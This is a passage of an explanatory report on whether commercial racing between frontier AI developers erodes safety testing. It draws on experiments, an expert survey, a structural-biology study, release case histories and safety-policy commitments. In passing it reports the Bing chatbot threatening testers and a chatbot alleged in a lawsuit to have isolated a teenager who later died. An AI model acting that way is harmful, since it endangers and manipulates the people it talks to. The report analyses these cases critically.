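Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, and only the size of the risk differed between groups. Testing whether competition makes people less careful would have required a group with no rival, or one with a smaller prize for winning. Without such a group, nobody can tell how many of the Unsafe choices came from rivalry rather than from the higher pay in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limitations but still recommend that policy aim to reduce competitive pressure,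 which may be good advice but is not something their experiment tested.

The copying suggests that a rival's conduct matters once a race has begun. It could also favour safety, since players were more likely to choose Safe when their rivals had just done so. This may give some encouragement to a developer that hopes to lead by example. However, the players saw each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and real companies know much less about the precautions their rivals take.

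In the game, a setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous model can harm many people outside the company. The experiment therefore cannot show whether players would have taken fewer risks with other people's money, out of conscience, or more, because they had nothing to lose themselves.

Losing also protected players from setbacks, so with a high cap they could do better by deliberately staying slightly behind. Real developers lack this protection, because a company in second place can release a dangerous model as easily as the leader. The players were also mostly young adults deciding alone for a few pounds, whereas executives have billions of dollars at stake and answer to boards and investors.

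### Language models in the same race

Some researchers use language models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the two-player race and compared them with the people in the original experiment. Both researchers who ran that experiment also worked on the new study.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

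People and Claude Opus 5 differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so hardly any of its races were near its average of 33%. The table of earnings shows that this policy is sensible if the rival chooses in the same way. In these races a copy of the same model controlled the rival company, whereas the people in the original experiment had to guess what a stranger would do.

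The models' choices also depended heavily on how the prompt described the executive's willingness to take risks. Unsafe choices were between 50 and 98 percentage points more common with the boldest description than with the most cautious, so the researchers can get nearly any level of caution from some models by changing a sentence. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

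A model can also give a valid answer without keeping track of the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story around the game then affected the model's choices when one letter meant Safe but not when the other did.

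Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, which comes closer to varying the amount of competition. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. But adding a company also changed the payments and lengthened the prompt, so the results don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

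These results are weak evidence about AI companies, because people decide when a company releases a model, and they have information, legal duties and career interests that the game leaves out. The results also do not measure how safe the models are, since "Unsafe" was only the name of a move in the game. The study is more useful as a warning against using language models to predict how people would behave in a race.

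### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

One of the 24 kinds of risk in the survey was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI for economic or strategic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial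 losses.

Assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average. This risk ranked at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, compared with about 21% for each of the other two.

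The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell by more than half, to about 7%, while their estimates for the other two risks fell by a little over two-fifths, to 12%. The experts may therefore consider racing easier to reduce than the dangers of the technology itself. But the survey did not specify the precautions, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing standards and another a binding international agreement.

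Experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, and just 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. The 95% confidence interval for their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 12.0% to 21.6%. This interval shows uncertainty about the average, not how much the experts disagreed. An average near 17% could come from a group in which everyone says 17%, or one in which five in six say 5% and the rest say 75%. Saeri and colleagues report that, across the risks they studied, experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

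The survey's wording limits what the answers can show about competition. The definition already states that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts estimated how much harm would follow and were not asked whether racing has that effect. Two experts could also have given the same answer for very different reasons, one fearing a cyberattack costing $100 billion and the other a war between states that kills millions.

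The panel may also have been more worried than other informed people. Some members volunteered, and people who study a danger for a living may have chosen the subject because it worries them. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Only nine panel members worked for a frontier AI company, so the survey provides little evidence about how people inside these companies see the pressure.

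Expert opinion is useful where direct evidence is scarce, since specialists may know about unpublished internal practices or near misses. But many of them have also read the economic models, so their agreement with those models is not an independent test. The Anh Han co-authored the Delphi study and helped design both the human experiment and one of the earlier race models. Many of the Delphi study's authors also served on its panel.

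### A measured race in structural biology

Structural biology offers better evidence on whether competition lowers quality, because researchers can measure both. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the field in *Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science* (2025). Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A team that spends longer on its analysis can produce a more accurate structure, but a rival may publish first.

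Journals generally require these scientists to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For many structures, the archive records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the result, so Hill and Stein could measure how long the work took. The archive also provides technical measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the molecule and how well the proposed structure fits the data. These measures do not depend on the team's fame or on how often others cite the work.

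Simply comparing crowded projects with uncrowded ones could mislead, because teams choose what to work on. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each protein structure's scientific potential by predicting its citations from facts known about the protein before the work began. They expected projects with more potential to attract more teams, and those teams to rush for fear of being beaten.

The data matched this prediction. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and at lower quality. The most important structures, which other scientists had most reason to rely on, therefore tended to be less accurate than they could have been.

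Work on important proteins could be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics consortia, large groups set up to determine many structures, whose scientists depended less on being first to publish. If difficulty explained the lower quality, the consortia's work on high-potential proteins should have suffered just as much, but the links between potential, speed and quality were weaker for the consortia.

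This comparison makes a causal explanation more convincing but does not prove it. Scientists in consortia may have had different equipment or procedures, and nobody assigned proteins to the two groups at random. Consortium scientists also had less to gain from publishing quickly even when no rival was close, so part of the difference may reflect a general eagerness to publish important work rather than fear of a competitor.

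The study is relevant to AI because it supports the claim that competition can make people less careful as well as lead them to release work sooner. It observed this among trained professionals whose reputations depend on their work, rather than among people playing a game for a few pounds. Like AI developers, these professionals had to choose whether to release their work now or keep checking it.

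The size of the effect could be quite different in AI than in science. A scientific team that comes second cannot recover the credit for being first, while an AI company that launches late can still win customers back, so the pressure on any single AI launch is weaker, although far more money is at stake. A large AI developer can also speed up its testing without doing less of it, while a small scientific laboratory may have only one or two people who can finish the analysis.

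Hill and Stein also measured the quality of the product, which other scientists can check. AI developers' customers have little reason to reward tests that protect other people, so rushing could reduce that testing more than it reduces the quality customers see.

Researchers cannot yet repeat the study on AI companies. They would need to know when each model was ready for testing, how long the tests lasted and how good its safeguards were, measured the same way for every developer. The Protein Data Bank gives scientists comparable information about thousands of structures, but AI has no equivalent archive, so evidence about the companies has to come mostly from individual releases.

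## The record of particular releases, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, frontier developers have often launched models within days or weeks of one another, and staff, former directors and bereaved families have accused some companies of rushing. Each case raises two questions: whether a rival made the company release its model sooner, and whether the company took less care as a result. Some of the evidence is sworn testimony, but much comes from unnamed employees or from lawsuits that no court has decided.

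### Chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It showed LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the public, and from August 2022 it let registered users try only a few narrow demonstrations. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because mistakes would hurt its reputation more.

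Caution also suited Google's business, since a chatbot that answered questions directly might reduce clicks on search advertisements. But it led some of the company's researchers to leave. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on LaMDA and wanted Google to release it, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By this account, rivals' progress removed the reason for holding Claude back, because a release that would have advanced the public frontier in 2022 added little to it a year later. Anthropic is the only source for its motives, and the company, then barely a year old, may also have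 had practical reasons to wait.

### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while it was still preparing its stronger model, GPT-4. The New York Times and The Atlantic reported in 2023, citing unnamed sources, that executives had ordered the release of a chatbot within weeks because they feared a rival would launch one first. The Atlantic identified the rival as Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic did not prevent a race by holding back its chatbot, because rumours of it were enough to alarm OpenAI.

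OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that outside developers could already use, so rushing the release brought forward a product more than a new capability. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former director, in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she has reasons to favour his side. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made the decision, not how well it had tested the chatbot.

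Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview that he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance. The Bing chatbot soon produced threats against some of its testers and declarations of love to a journalist. Within ten days, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

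Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model and that it could only have discovered this from real users. This is a fair example of iterative deployment, since the company found a fault in use and quickly reduced it. But Microsoft had received a warning before the larger launch, from a smaller trial in India, where a user complained on a company forum in November 2022 about the chatbot's rude and erratic answers.

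Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy at OpenAI until 2024, testified in Musk's case that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not consider the model very dangerous but thought OpenAI needed to set a precedent for more powerful ones. When a former OpenAI researcher described the Indian test to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4 and then confirmed it. Campbell's testimony is good evidence that a company skipped a safety review, but the test began before Google had announced Bard, so no launch by Google can explain it.

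Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tested Bard considered it unfit for release. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled her reviewers' judgment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards.

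Bard is the clearest case of a rival's launch changing a company's decision. When Google released it in March 2023, it ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the kind of model Google had withheld a year earlier. Commercial fear may not have been the only reason for the change, because ChatGPT had also shown Google that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its errors. But that lesson alone would have given Google little reason to hurry, and the reported presentation suggests that Google knowingly accepted more risk. Geoffrey Hinton later described the period of Bard's launch as the end of Google's restraint.

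### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, made a more serious accusation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He accused Altman of releasing it without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert on nonprofit organisations to judge this conduct, assuming the accusation was true. The expert said that no board could accept it, but his answer is not evidence that it happened.

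On 18 May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury never reached the merits of his complaint, Fortune (2026) reports. Even a verdict on the merits might not have addressed the releases, because the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk said he would appeal, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reports.

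Opposing lawyers could at least challenge the witnesses, which gives their testimony an advantage over anonymous remarks to reporters. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, Campbell gave what she called a "speculative opinion" that OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's AI company.

### GPT-4o and the week of tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also alleged that OpenAI had planned to release the model late in 2024 and spent only seven days testing it (Daily Citizen, *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*).

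Two June 2026 complaints from the Tech Justice Law Project, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, allege that Altman personally overruled his safety team and squeezed months of tests into one week. Both quote an employee who said that managers "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

Three lawsuits repeat the allegation, but they are not independent evidence for it. The employee's remark comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, and nobody has yet tested it in court. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, although it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the team that ran the tests said the team had completed them but did not want to work that way again. These accounts make it likely that OpenAI compressed some of its testing, but not that it skipped any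 tests.

The disputed week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, outside testers, whose job was to provoke harmful behaviour, used successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. "A week of testing" therefore understates how much testing OpenAI did before the launch, but the dates also show that outside testers were still working six weeks after it. Some of that later work concerned features, such as the new voice mode, that most users did not yet have.

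A longer test for weapons risks might not have prevented the harm that the Raine family alleges. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a chatbot that formed a relationship with Adam and drew him away from people close to him. Before the launch, OpenAI also changed its guidance on users who discuss self-harm. According to TIME, OpenAI told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. This change is more closely connected to the alleged harm than the length of the tests is. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, blames the race with Google for both the weaker safeguards and the shorter tests, but a company that wants people to keep using its product could make the same change to its guidance even if it had no rival.

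Even if the plaintiffs are right about the reason for the date, OpenAI had little at stake. Google had been offering Gemini models since December 2023, and it had announced the date of its conference two months in advance. OpenAI could win a day or so of attention by launching first. If it had launched two weeks later, it would have lost some publicity, but few customers would have committed to Google in the meantime.

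### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to look for dangers in new models. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources said they had received "just days" for work that used to take several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason through problems before answering. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

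According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources attributed the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. They also criticised the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether customised versions of its models, trained further on specialised data, could help people make biological weapons. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Some safety tests also used checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that developers go on to change.

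OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable defence for tests that repeat known questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It is less convincing when experts are looking for unexpected abilities, because they need time to try something, study the result and devise a better attempt. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" because more capable models call for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

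Outside evaluators give some independent support for parts of this account. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released it in February 2025. METR later wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean that OpenAI had given it less time than for the earlier o1, though some readers took it that way. METR's experience therefore confirms that evaluators had little time in early 2025, but not that the time was still shrinking.

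By June 2026, access had improved in other respects. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without some of its safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, according to METR (2026). But METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Reports that a developer must approve may understate problems, whereas leaks to the press tend to exaggerate them because satisfied employees rarely call reporters.

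The decline from six months to days coincided with the arrival of strong competitors, but other things also changed. GPT-4 was a new kind of product for OpenAI, which had to work out what to test and how. By 2025 the company had routines, software and experience with similar models. To estimate the effect of competition, one would need to know how much OpenAI would have shortened the tests without it.

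### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a short one three weeks later, and in the meantime anyone could use the model in its app. A Google product manager told TechCrunch that the company was launching models faster to keep up with the industry. She also said that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and that it published documentation only when a model left its experimental stage.

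Critics, including 60 British politicians who signed an open letter in August 2025, accused Google of breaking a promise of transparency made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google was early by its own rule, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was officially experimental or in preview until June. But the risk to the public depends on who can use a model, whatever the company calls that stage. The dates are certain, so this case is better documented than most. They show that outsiders could not check Google's safety work while people were already using the model, but not that the work was poor.

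The response was more urgent the next time the lead changed. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Altman declared his "code red" in early December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Google's launch. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the extra staff had helped but were not the reason for launching that week, and that the model had been in development for many months.

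Both accounts can be true. A frontier model takes more than 23 days to build from scratch, so Google's launch could not have caused OpenAI to create GPT-5.2, but it could have led OpenAI to finish the last stages a week or two sooner. Rivalry can affect safety most in those stages, because much of the testing takes place then.

### The launches of autumn 2026

Google was behind again by September 2026. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described Gemini 4 as long awaited after Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, rather than opening it to everyone at once. This suggests that falling behind does not always make a company careless.

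Google also gave selected security specialists access to the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon first while it continued to test safeguards, and it did not say when others would get access, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. It announced Carbon on the day its parent company, Alphabet, published quarterly results, when investors were paying close attention.

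Two weeks later Google opened Carbon to paying customers, one day after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, cel mai puternic model AI al companiei*. A day is too short to prepare such a launch, so Fable 5.2 could have influenced the date but hardly the decision to widen access. Outsiders cannot tell whether two weeks was long enough, because that depends on what the specialists found and how Google responded.

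Google also competed on price. Carbon's introductory price was about a fifth that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a quarter that of Fable 5.2. Google planned to double it after November, which would still leave Carbon much cheaper than either. Customers gained from this rivalry, and a company can lower its price without testing less. Discounts also give a company that launches late another way to win back customers, which weakens the argument that it must launch quickly or lose them for good.

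Google introduced two more models in November, Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, according to its post *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 among that month's new models. It presents OpenAI's launches as a reply to Google's, but the only basis for this is the order of the launches. OpenAI had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, so a developer could still decide not to launch even in the busiest season so far.

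### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model in its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, and between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median leader held the top score for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the longest of any model after GPT-4.

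These figures help explain why developers shorten their tests. Six months of testing, as for GPT-4, would now last almost four times as long as the typical lead. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 for another six months instead of releasing it in August 2025, the model would have launched in February 2026 with a score of 150, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 156.

Shorter delays would have set developers back much less. In Epoch's table, no rival surpassed GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro came out 103 days later. OpenAI's own o3-pro already held first place, so OpenAI could have tested GPT-5 for another three months without another company taking the lead. But it could not have known this in August 2025, and a company that expects to be overtaken at any moment may hurry even when it has months to spare.

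The count of 17 also overstates the turnover between companies, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and together they kept the company in the lead for 194 days, until the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI led again from April 2025, first with o3, then with o3-pro and GPT-5. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI offered developers the stronger GPT-5 Pro.

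Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.4, each with an uncertainty range about nine points wide. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place by one point in June 2026, but Epoch's later figures put it 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch says it adopted a new statistical method in November 2026 to estimate such uncertainty better.

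The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for the shorter leads. Competition may have become fiercer, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to match it. The second explanation would make 2023 a poor starting point for measuring a trend. But even without GPT-4, a median lead of seven weeks means the leading developers are close.

First place on the index also matters less to sales than the attention it gets might suggest. Before Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic had last held first place in 2024, according to ProPakistani. Yet Anthropic's revenue was already growing very quickly. Customers evidently stayed with or moved to a company whose models were near the top but not first.

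### Coincidence and selection

Launches can cluster without any company reacting to another. Developers buy the same generations of chips at about the same time, so they may also finish training at about the same time. New methods also spread quickly. After OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, several companies worked on similar reasoning models, which appeared within months of one another.

Some releases would cluster by chance. If three developers each released six important models a year on random dates, a given release would have a 39% chance of falling within a week of a rival's. Same-day launches would be rarer, at about one pair every three years. The launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026, is therefore more suggestive of competitive timing than a gap of a week would be. But a company can match a rival's date by holding back a finished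 model, which doesn't reduce its testing.

The evidence about motive and about care is easier to compare side by side.

| Release | Evidence that a rival affected the timing | Evidence that the company took less care |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Unnamed people quoted in the press | Sworn testimony that management bypassed the board |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Public remarks by Microsoft's chief executive | Sworn testimony that an earlier trial preceded a safety review |
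| Bard, March 2023 | Internal presentation, as reported | Unnamed employees; the responsible manager disputes it |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Allegations in lawsuits | Unnamed employee and lawsuits; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A manager's remark about Google's general pace | Published dates, which concern documentation only |
| o3, April 2025 | Unnamed people quoted in the press | Eight unnamed testers, partly supported by METR; OpenAI cites automation |
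| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | "Code red" and a press report; OpenAI disputes the motive | Delayed work on other products, not on safety |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026 | One day between launches | Google restricted access for two weeks first |

Competition affected the timing of several of these releases, and executives sometimes said so. The evidence that it reduced precautions is weaker. It is strongest for Bard, where the reported presentation and the overruled review both suggest that precautions were reduced, and for o3, where several testers gave similar accounts. In the other cases, the evidence concerns something other than testing or rests on claims that the company denies.

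These cases are also a small and unusual sample. Epoch's index covers 168 models released since January 2023, and only a handful drew such complaints. Reporters and lawyers look for launches that went wrong, and employees who saw a careful one have nothing to report. On the other hand, outsiders would not hear about a shortened test if no harm followed and the staff kept quiet, so no one can tell from the number of complaints how common shortened testing is.

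A better study would compare how long developers tested each of many releases with when rivals were expected to launch. Scheduled events would be especially useful because Google, for example, sets the date of its conference months ahead, regardless of whether OpenAI's next model is ready. If developers regularly shortened their tests in the weeks before a rival's conference, the readiness of their models and shared hardware could not easily explain it.

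## The reasons companies give for not waiting

A company's reasons for hurrying are rarely clear from its launch dates, but several frontier developers have stated in writing when they would relax their precautions because of a rival. Their executives have defended this reasoning in essays, interviews and documents for investors.

### Competitor clauses

In April 2025 OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of its own models if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only after confirming what the rival had done, and only if the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

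Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a broader reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It wrote that some precautions achieve little unless all developers take them, and that its own use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules. For example, a company can spend heavily on guarding its model's weights, but this achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere.

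Together, such clauses could let one careless company lower standards across the industry. If a developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguards to a level still above that developer's, and Google could then cite both companies as a reason to reduce its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit the decline, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

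### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic originally made a stronger commitment, stating that its 2023 safety framework implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion, quotes this statement, and one participant warned that people sometimes read too much into such statements. In October 2024 Anthropic repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it reserved the right to lower those safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

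Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). It said that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead. His remark goes further than the policy, in which Anthropic wrote only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe" and acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also goes further than Gan's model of the race, in which a developer that slows down alone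 still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. The two that could make it delay a model apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could do the work of its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
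- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a company to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless. Delay would hurt the company most in that situation, which may also be when it would do the most good for everyone else.

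OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI may lower a safeguard only after confirming that a rival has gone ahead, so it has to keep the safeguard when it doesn't know. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, and may otherwise proceed. Since companies know little about each other's unreleased models, this difference could matter more than any other detail of the two policies.

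Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April 2026 to say that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances as well. The sentence remains in version 3.4 (July 2026), but it is only a promise to consider a pause, which is much weaker than promising to pause.

Some of Anthropic's commitments still apply whatever its rivals do, including one to keep at least its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. If it justifies going ahead partly by saying that other developers' models pose the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and explain how this affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These rules at least require Anthropic to put its case in writing, so outsiders can check it for mistakes.

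People who followed the policy disagree about how much changed. Its defenders can point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another online discussion, replied that the Anthropic employees he talked to over several years never described the commitment as conditional on other companies. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but a reader of the 2023 announcement could reasonably have expected Anthropic to stop on its own if necessary, and some people may have taken jobs there for that reason.

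In June 2026 Anthropic called for a pause in AI development, on the condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. The technology blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic later delayed training its next flagship model without waiting for other developers, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that acting alone helps nobody.

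The company also had to explain why it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, it said the call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, which it expected developers could soon train. This is consistent with the policy's focus on highly capable models. It also means that a company can support a slowdown in principle and keep launching products on schedule as long as it judges its models to be below the threshold.

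### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic circulated a confidential draft of its prospectus in September 2026 and made the prospectus public on 26 October. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes the draft, in which Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its returns were unclear. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety.

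In the public version of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress and that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also warned that its models might advance too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

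David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety. In a close reading of the IPO filing, thezvi writes that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did.

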